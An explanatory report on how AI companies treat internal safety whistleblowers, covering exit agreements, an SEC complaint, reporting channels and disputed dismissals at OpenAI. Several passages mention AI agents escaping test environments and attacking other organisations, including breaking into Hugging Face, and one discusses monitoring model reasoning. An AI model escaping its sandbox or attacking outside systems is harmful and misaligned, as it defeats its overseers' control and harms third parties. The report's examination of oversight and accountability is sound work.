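# How AI developers respond to internal safety whistleblowers, and the role of race dynamics

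## Who counts as an AI safety whistleblower, and what a response consists of

An AI safety whistleblower is a current or former insider of an AI company who reports a safety danger, or a broken safety promise, to someone able to act on it. Most public cases concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to let staff take their concerns to regulators and the public. Such warnings have since become common in the news. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who believed the models' power was growing faster than people's ability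 to control them.

### What whistleblowing means

*Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli, provides the definition of whistleblowing that most researchers use: present or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. This excludes critics who were never members of the organisation. It also excludes the chief executive, because Near and Miceli reserve the word for people who lack the authority to stop the practice themselves.

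The difficult word is "illegitimate". For Near and Miceli, an activity is legitimate when the organisation's members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to do it. An employee who dislikes an accepted practice and suggests a better one is dissenting, not whistleblowing. But they concede that legitimacy depends on who is judging, and people in AI disagree about it a great deal. Managers may regard training ever more capable models as the company's normal business, while some of their researchers regard it as a gamble with other people's lives.

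Much criticism from inside AI companies is not whistleblowing. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes researchers who publicly criticise their employers' decisions, keep their jobs, and push executives towards stronger safety measures and government oversight. Most of this criticism is argument about policy. It becomes whistleblowing when the researcher discloses a practice that others could not see.

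Near and Miceli observed that some employees, such as internal auditors, have a duty to report wrongdoing, even if colleagues press them to keep quiet. Safety researchers are in much the same position, so it may be unclear where their job ends and whistleblowing begins. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, describes a dispute at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. The researchers say that their outside contacts fell within their jobs, while the company says that they mishandled sensitive information.

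Near and Miceli took part of their framework from the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 distinguished two options for a dissatisfied member of an organisation, leaving ("exit") and speaking up ("voice"). Whistleblowing is a form of voice. A researcher who resigns quietly has chosen only exit, and outsiders learn nothing from it. In many of the best-known AI cases, people did both, using their resignation as the occasion to give a warning.

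### Four kinds of insider

Journalists often use "whistleblower" for four people who are doing rather different things.

Months before OpenAI's models attacked other organisations in 2026, two employees e-mailed top executives about weak security, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Scholars disagree over whether internal complaints like this count as whistleblowing. Some reserve the word for people who report outside their organisation. Near and Miceli include internal reports because, they argue, any report shows that somebody knows of the wrongdoing and intends to stop it. According to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, the great majority of employees report problems internally and do not want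 bad publicity for their employer.

Other insiders go to an authority, such as a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature. After resigning from OpenAI, Saunders (2024) testified to the US Senate that he had left because he lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions by themselves. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the Microsoft engineer Shane Jones complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about harmful images from the company's Copilot Designer. Some authorities now invite such reports. In September 2026 New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to a staff report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

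A leaker passes documents to the press or the public, often anonymously, and may not be the person who first complained. In the OpenAI case, for example, the employees who wrote the e-mails may not be the people who told reporters about them. Sometimes it is unclear whether a leaker was an insider. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, could not determine this for the source of the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak of records on offshore companies.

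The last group is people who resign and warn the public. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several researchers who built safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic left publicly within about a week in February 2026. This group fits the 1985 definition least well. A resignation statement may disclose a specific practice, or it may only express alarm, in which case the public learns what an informed person believes but not what the company did.

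One person can pass through several of these roles. Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as a process that starts again when the first complaint brings no result, and Beri and Baker found that pattern in their 30 cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation. By the last report, more than 80% had gone to an outside party. The true share who go outside is probably lower, because Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of notable whistleblowers, which are unlikely to include people whose managers quietly fixed the problem.

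### Three kinds of claim

The content of an insider's allegation matters at least as much as the route used to report it, because the content determines what evidence could show whether the allegation is true.

Some insiders allege that their company broke a rule or a promise. Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it in June 2026. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted those directives (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). These are one side's allegations, and xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. But a court can check them, because messages and test records should show whether Musk gave the directives and whether the company ran the tests.

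Other insiders say that a safeguard is inadequate. The two OpenAI employees wrote that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's reprint of the same article (2026). Checking this requires access to the monitoring system, the skill to probe it and a view of how much monitoring is enough. That view is partly a judgement, so two competent engineers could examine the same system and disagree. OpenAI's models later escaped their test environments, which makes the warning more credible, but the sequence alone does not establish that they escaped through the gap the employees had described.

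The third kind of claim is a forecast of catastrophe. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts one example, Jacob Coxon's warning of possible human extinction on leaving Anthropic in September 2026. Nobody can verify such a forecast in advance, but outsiders can examine the reasons for it, look at the forecaster's record and ask whether well-placed colleagues agree. A senior colleague publicly agreed with Coxon, according to *Gambling with our lives* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026). This is decent evidence that the fear is sincere and that others in the company share it, but much weaker evidence that the fear is correct, since colleagues read the same papers and talk to one another.

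Policy writers sometimes divide these concerns differently. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a policy paper, lists illegal conduct, breaches of a company's public commitments, and significant risks to public welfare. The last category covers both weak safeguards and forecasts of harm, which are worth separating because a tester can check an existing safeguard now by trying to get past it.

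Real complaints combine different kinds of allegations. Kim's lawsuit alleges disregard of Musk's directives, a lack of safety mechanisms, and neglect of safety that "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, including the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A company can rebut the weakest allegation and appear to have answered them all.

### Why AI is an awkward case

In a textbook whistleblowing case, an employee finds a criminal fraud that can be proved from the company's accounts. AI safety complaints often involve no fraud, no crime and no records that prove the claim.

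Much of what AI insiders fear is legal. *A Right to Warn* objects that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on lawbreaking, while many of the dangers that worry its signatories are not yet regulated. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical company whose own safety test reveals that users could trick its new model into planning and carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under intense pressure to match its rivals' releases, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold, both specialists in AI law, could not say with confidence that the company had broken any law. They also doubted that an employee fired for telling the government would have had any remedy under the law of 2025. Lawmakers have tried to close that gap. For example, one bill in Congress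 would not require the employee to prove that anyone broke the law, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

A whistleblower's evidence is usually a trade secret. AI companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protections work, and the *Right to Warn* signatories complained that the companies had only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal study, treats trade secrecy and the opacity of the technology itself as reasons to pay more attention to whistleblowing in AI. The companies also have a real interest in secrecy, because a document that would prove a danger may also be valuable to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold accept that a carelessly drafted law could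 let a disgruntled employee take valuable technical secrets to a rival company.

Few outsiders can judge the evidence even when they have it. Bullock and Arnold point out that often only the people who built a model know enough to identify its risks. Nearly all of them work for private companies, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that US whistleblower protection is generally weaker in the private sector than in government. So when an insider and the company disagree, the public often has no easy way to tell who is right.

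Race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to spend less time on safety because a rival may get ahead, make all of this harder. Suppose two companies are building similar models, and each would like three more months of testing. If only one takes the extra time, it loses customers, investors and perhaps staff. Each therefore has a reason to cut its testing short, even if both would prefer that neither did. Insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic accuse managers of putting the race, including the race with China, ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. The effect of competition is hard to isolate in any one decision, though, because a company with no serious rival would still have release dates and investors who want them met.

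### The five responses

Near and Miceli divided an organisation's response into two decisions, whether to stop the reported practice and whether to punish the whistleblower. A company can do both or neither. This scheme is useful but rather coarse for AI companies, because it has no obvious place for a contract that an employee signed years before noticing anything wrong. This report uses its own five categories below, and the boundaries between them are not sharp.

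1. Restricting speech beforehand. The usual tools are confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement clauses, which forbid a person to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by declining to sign such an agreement on leaving OpenAI, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from a group that supports AI whistleblowers. This response is the hardest to measure, because nobody can count the warnings that a contract prevented.

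2. Removing the person, by dismissal or by a transfer away from the work in question. Removal amounts to retaliation only if the company did it because of the report, and companies nearly always give another reason. Beri and Baker judged that between 57% and 67% of their whistleblowers met retaliation of some kind, with the same caution about famous cases.

3. Answering or dismissing the substance. At its best this means publishing evidence that the safeguard works. At its worst it is silence, or a remark about the critic's motives. In between lies the denial of relevance, a reply that leaves the facts of a claim standing and says that they do not bear on safety, on present products or on the company's duties.

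4. Appealing to competition. The competition argument is the claim that a company should not slow down alone, because less careful rivals would then lead. Unlike a denial, it is compatible with accepting everything the insider said about the danger. Near and Miceli proposed that an organisation is likelier to halt a disputed practice when it has alternatives, and likelier to punish the whistleblower when it has none. The competition argument is, in effect, a claim to have none.

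5. Agreeing. This ranges from a chief executive's statement that the critic has a point to a change in what the company builds or when it releases it. The statement costs much less than the change.

A company may use several of these responses at once, or move quickly from one to another. In May 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to accept broad limits on criticism or lose their equity. Bullock and Arnold recount that the company soon apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

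## Contracts and internal reporting channels

A company can influence a disclosure before anyone makes it by setting penalties for speaking publicly, usually in a contract, and by giving employees a way to raise concerns internally. OpenAI is the best-documented example of both.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the exit agreement that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign. According to the passage of her report quoted in Willison (2024), it forbade former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a breach. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity, the shares they had already earned by working there. Piper wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

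OpenAI's non-disparagement clause restricted more than an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which covers only a company's secrets. It also covered critical opinions, even about public information. A former employee who told an interviewer that OpenAI's published safety plan was too weak would have broken the agreement without revealing any secrets.

When a safety researcher leaves a company without criticizing it, outsiders may reasonably take the silence as mild evidence that things are fine. That inference fails if a contract forbids criticism, but outsiders could correct for this only if they knew about the contract, which the secrecy term hid. The term also made it harder for people who were leaving to find out who had refused to sign and what had happened to them.

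The threat to equity made the other terms hard to refuse. Companies often pay departing staff extra in return for silence, and an employee can turn down that money. OpenAI was instead threatening to take back pay for work already done.

Suppose an engineer leaves with $2 million in vested shares and $300,000 in other savings. Signing costs no money, but refusing puts 87% of the engineer's wealth at risk. If the engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the company will cancel the shares, the expected loss from refusing is $200,000.

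That figure understates the cost, because losing almost everything hurts more than proportionally. Economists often model this by valuing each outcome at the logarithm of a person's wealth. With wealth measured in millions of dollars, refusing is worth 0.9 × ln(2.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.3) ≈ 0.63, the same as having about $1.88 million for certain. So the engineer should be willing to give up roughly $420,000 to avoid the gamble, more than twice the expected loss. Someone with the same shares and another $10 million elsewhere would give up only about $217,000. The threat is therefore strongest for people who have little besides their shares, and the benefits of speaking up go mostly to other people.

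Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign anyway, and so remained free to criticise OpenAI and to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

The company's position changed within days. It first told Vox (2024) that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity for declining to sign. People close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." About a day after the article appeared, chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the exit documents had included a provision on cancelling equity. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his apology, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

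The first point, the absence of cancellations, is compatible with the threat having worked very well, because a company never has to carry out a threat that everyone obeys. The second point is hard to assess. A follow-up report by Piper showed Altman's signature on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. Executives sometimes sign documents they have not read closely, but these terms affected everyone who left.

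On 23 May OpenAI began releasing former employees from their non-disparagement clauses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes a message telling them that the company had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". On those terms, Kokotajlo's shares were safe too. But Bloomberg reported that the release covered only a majority of past employees, and anyone still under the old terms could not have said so. OpenAI later answered *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. OpenAI said that it still used non-disparagement clauses, but only in specific cases where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

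### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's apology was about public criticism, but its contracts may also have discouraged people from talking to the government, which is legally more serious. In June 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, and on 1 July they wrote to its chairman, Gary Gensler. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, they alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The agreements also allegedly made employees give up any whistleblower award, the share of a penalty that the SEC can pay to the person whose information led to it. In Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the whistleblowers' lawyers called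 the contracts illegal and said they blocked employees from raising legitimate concerns about AI safety with regulators.

The main rule they invoked was SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation. The rule expressly covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement, so a company can break it without suing anyone or cancelling any shares. But it applies only to reports about securities violations. It would protect an employee who believed a model was dangerous only if the facts also suggested something like misleading investors.

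Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, gave the letter to reporters. In a statement carried by ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, he said the agreements had to change. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, expressing concern that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators".

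WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* quotes the public reply from OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong. She said that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Outsiders could not check the first claim until OpenAI (2024) published the policy that October. The second claim concerned only limits on criticism, so it did not answer the allegations about prior consent and awards.

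The outcome of the complaint is unclear. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, told The Washington Post (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*) that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of an announcement could mean that an investigation is open, that it has closed, or that there never was one.

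### Non-disparagement at other companies

OpenAI's rivals have handled non-disparagement clauses differently. Anthropic publicly renounced them in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies. Meta has enforced one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids Wynn-Williams to promote the memoir *Careless People* or disparage the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Wynn-Williams was not an AI researcher, but a researcher who signed the same term on leaving would have good reason to take it seriously. The US labour board had earlier ruled that some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were illegally broad.

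### Internal channels in 2026

Most internal reporting channels are hard to see from outside the company. Of the five leading Western developers, only OpenAI has published a general whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has published part of its policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published none, although Google and Meta describe some reporting routes in public codes of conduct.

The table below combines OpenAI's January 2026 policy, the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute in 2025 and 2026, and AIWI's account of Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rely largely on what the companies say about documents that outsiders cannot read.

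| Company | Policy public? | Who may report | To whom | Anonymous reports | Deadlines | Reports to outside authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Current staff, contractors and other service providers; former staff in the EU | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or an anonymous line | Yes, with two-way messages | For misconduct, 2 working days to acknowledge and 30 days to update; none for safety concerns | Protected, with no need to tell the company |
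| Anthropic | In part | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Yes, through an outside provider | None found | Protected, by its own account |
| Google DeepMind | No | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | Several routes under Google's code of conduct | Yes, with technical safeguards | 7 days to acknowledge, 30 to update, 90 to conclude, by its own account | Protected, by its own account |
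| Meta | No | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | For AI risks, a planned route to the Chief AI Officer and others | Planned for AI risks | None found | Some information given to staff |
| xAI | No | Not stated | Manager, HR or Legal | Yes, with no technical safeguards specified | None | Protected if made to a competent regulator |

All five companies told the Future of Life Institute that the staff who handle whistleblower reports can open investigations independently, even into senior management, and can hire outside experts without approval. This was the strongest answer they could choose. It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether it is true in practice.

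OpenAI's policy, which is available to read, divides reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns" (OpenAI, 2026). Reports of misconduct, which includes deliberate violations of the company's AI policies, lead to a conventional investigation in which someone gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether a person broke a rule. Safety concerns go to the Compliance team, which reviews them with subject experts and may pass them to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI expressly does not count this review as a formal investigation.

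The safety review is meant to determine whether the right people made a decision with enough information. Suppose an engineer reports that a new model's safeguards against misuse are inadequate. If the responsible managers considered the safeguards and approved the release, Compliance can close the matter as a business decision, even if the engineer's technical criticism is correct. This approach has some merit, because compliance officers are poorly placed to settle a disagreement between researchers, and OpenAI notes that people can disagree about safety in good faith. But the process offers little to an employee who thinks the responsible managers made the wrong decision, and that is a common kind of AI safety complaint.

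Outside the EU, OpenAI's policy covers employees, contractors and others who provide services to the company. It does not mention former employees, even though many AI whistleblowers speak out only after resigning.

OpenAI's policy lets staff report to any regulator, law enforcement agency or legislature without telling the company first, but it lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. Treating leaks this way is in tension with OpenAI's answer to a Future of Life Institute survey, which asked whether companies protect disclosures to outside parties such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "Full", then added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to enforcement agencies.

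Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments on how it tests and safeguards more capable models. A second, unpublished policy covers lawbreaking and other misconduct. Employees cannot use a policy like the published one to report the breach of a pledge that their company has withdrawn, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic said in 2025 that its policies also covered credible safety concerns even when no rule had been broken. That would include much of what the published policy leaves out, but outsiders cannot check the wording.

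Meta is writing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. All such reports would ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer, among others, which seems unsuitable for complaints about decisions that officer may have made. xAI's policy, as the company described it in 2025, covers only violations of law. Since much of what AI insiders fear is legal, the policy probably excludes most of the safety warnings this report covers.

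### How good the channels are

Two groups have tried to assess these policies systematically. The Future of Life Institute rates each company on 29 items, drawn mainly from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The items cover reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI. The institute scores each item from 0 to 10 and gives a 0 when no information is available.

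Anthropic's average score rose from 4.7 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) to 5.7 in July 2026. Google's rose from 4.9 to 5.6, OpenAI's from 4.8 to 5.4, and Meta's from 2.2 to 4.7, while xAI's stayed at 1.0. Some of Meta's rise is probably due to better disclosure rather than better protection, because Meta answered the whistleblowing questions in 2026 but not in 2025. xAI did not answer in 2026, so its score is based on what it said in 2025.

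Small differences between the scores mean very little. OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes a line that lets the company exchange messages with anonymous reporters. Google received 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it had told the Institute that it did so. The Institute also admits that it cannot verify what companies tell it.

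No company scored any points for monitoring retaliation in the twelve months after an investigation, and only Google scored any for letting whistleblowers appeal. The oversight category includes measuring whether the reporting system works and having outsiders audit it. Meta scored 2 in this category because it trains its staff, and every other company scored 0. The Institute points out that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so it seems reasonable to expect the same of other large companies.

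The second group is AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for companies to publish their policies. It worked with outside specialists in whistleblowing and employment law to review OpenAI's original three-page policy, using the EU directive and the principles of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. It then sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the 13-page replacement at least partly addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI had told AIWI that a revision was already under way, so AIWI cannot take full credit for the changes.

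AIWI called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. But it found no route of appeal, no clear independence from executives and lawyers, and nothing to show that employees could enforce the promise against retaliation beyond their existing statutory rights. AIWI also credited OpenAI with new deadlines for acknowledging reports and providing updates, but the policy gives those deadlines only for misconduct reports. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to tell the employee when its review has ended but sets no deadline.

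AIWI supported the Institute's research on whistleblowing policies and used the Institute's data in its own review. The agreement between these two assessments is therefore slightly weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

Neither group has good evidence on whether employees know about the channels or trust them. The Institute's standard for good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but it cites no such survey for any of the nine companies. AIWI says that many employees learn too late that their company has a whistleblowing system, but it gives no figures.

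Employees may also be right to be wary of reporting internally. AIWI reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, and that people who report internally first account for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. If taken at face value, these figures imply that people who report internally first face retaliation about six times as often as people who do not. The comparison is rough because the two figures describe different groups. The difference also arises partly because an employer cannot punish a report it does not know about, but this is a real advantage of reporting externally first. Companies that want to hear about problems early have to offer employees something to offset it.

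### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential, the clearest being security. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser. If a former employee had published the list to prove how dangerous the model was, attackers would have been able to exploit the vulnerabilities before anyone could fix them. The companies also have trade secrets to keep from rivals.

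A subtler argument for confidentiality is that it protects candid debate. OpenAI asks staff in its policy to disagree openly about decisions, and notes that resolving a safety concern can require a lot of context. If researchers expect their memos to appear in a newspaper, they will probably write fewer memos or more guarded ones. That would be bad for safety, because an engineer's written objection is often the best record that a danger was foreseeable.

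These reasons justify a ban on publishing technical secrets, and perhaps on repeating what colleagues said in private, but not a lifelong ban on criticism, because a person can criticise a company using only public information. The best defence of a lifelong ban is that two parties may freely agree to stop attacking each other, for instance when they settle a lawsuit. That defence is much weaker when the company offers in return only shares that the employee has already earned.

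The secrecy term in OpenAI's exit agreement seems to have no justification on these grounds, because knowing that a former employee has promised not to criticise OpenAI would not help anyone copy a model or attack a computer. A requirement to get the company's consent before contacting federal authorities is nearly as hard to defend. Regulators routinely handle trade secrets, and the company would learn from the request who is about to report it. Making employees give up whistleblower awards doesn't protect information either.

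Security is also a poor reason to keep a whistleblowing policy private, because a document that explains whom to contact and how long an answer will take contains little that a competitor could use. OpenAI published its policy without obvious harm, though Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raises the question of how much of the decision was public relations, since it followed a damaging row.

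Disclosure to the press is the hard case. A journalist may be unable to judge which technical details are dangerous, and publication cannot be undone. But a flat prohibition leaves an employee with no other channel if the company and the regulator both do nothing. EU law takes a middle course, which OpenAI sets out in an appendix to its policy. The law may protect a public disclosure when earlier reports brought no appropriate action in time, when the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or when reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. OpenAI already has to work with these exceptions for its European staff, which makes it harder to argue that they would be unworkable elsewhere.

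## Dismissals and the dispute over their reason

OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns, but it treats leaks as misconduct. An employee who discusses a safety problem with an outside expert may be raising a concern or leaking. When the company dismisses such an employee, the employee usually attributes the dismissal to raising the concern, while the company attributes it to a breach of confidentiality or trust.

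The evidence that could settle the dispute tends to stay private because publishing it is risky for both sides. A company that releases a personnel file risks a lawsuit and may reveal the information it says it was protecting. A dismissed researcher who publishes the disputed documents to show they were harmless commits the breach the company alleges.

### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incident, and it published a detailed report in late August.

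Two of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed had worked on that investigation. Tomek Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also took part. Both also worked on monitorability, which is how well people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

METR's access was already a sensitive subject. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) released a letter to OpenAI citing press reports that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. Three days later Sam Altman publicly committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access.

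The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's allegation that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI also accused them of "violating our policies and breaking the trust essential to our work". The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

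On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they described as responsible for safety oversight. Each also gave their own account of events on social media.

Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, the three argued that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the work. They wrote that Korbak made every effort to follow those policies as they stood at the time.

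Balesni's account is mostly about outsiders other than METR. He was organising commitments among AI companies to keep their models monitorable, which he could hardly do without talking to people at other organisations. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The letter mentions his part in the Hugging Face investigation but describes no exchange with METR.

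Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's e-mail. She did not mention any contact with METR as the reason for her dismissal. By her account, the company had given her access to the executive's e-mail for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She said the executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

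OpenAI announced the three dismissals together, but these accounts describe different conduct, so the company could have a good case against one person and a poor case against another.

The researchers also denied a rumour that they had leaked information to The Information, a technology news site, for its 1 September article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that the article had hurt their own efforts to get companies to limit models that are hard to monitor. They had also heard an allegation about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised the allegation with them.

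OpenAI replied on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its central claim, that an investigation "found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also alleged "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It alleged to Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

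OpenAI does not appear to have published anything more specific since then, although twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported their request at the end of October.

Both sides accept that the three researchers did valuable safety work, and OpenAI praised their willingness to challenge ideas. Both also want companies across the industry to keep their models monitorable. They disagree about whether the rules on sharing information were clear, whether the researchers broke them, and whether the alleged breach was the real reason for the dismissals.

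Both could be right on the first point, because a general ban on sharing confidential material might be clear even though nobody had settled what METR was allowed to see.

The researchers' denial is also carefully limited. They wrote that they had acted in good faith and did not believe they had gone outside the mandates of their jobs. They could honestly have written this even if they had broken a rule by mistake. They also could not have denied any allegations that OpenAI never told them about. But OpenAI has been even vaguer, since it has not publicly identified any document, recipient or specific rule.

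### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Timnit Gebru

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed a report that the company had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was not clear what information the two had supposedly leaked.

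Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, reports his further claim that before firing him, OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company and his activities during the board's attempt to remove Altman. He said the company then told him that the security memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

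The alleged leak involved a different document, a set of ideas about safety and security measures that he had sent months earlier to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed sensitive details first, and that colleagues shared such drafts all the time.

Both sides accept that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns, but they dispute whether this led to his dismissal. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns "did not lead to his separation", and it rejected his description of the security incident. If his account of the conversation is accurate, the alleged leak and the memo both contributed to the decision, so the leak, even if real, would not fully explain his dismissal.

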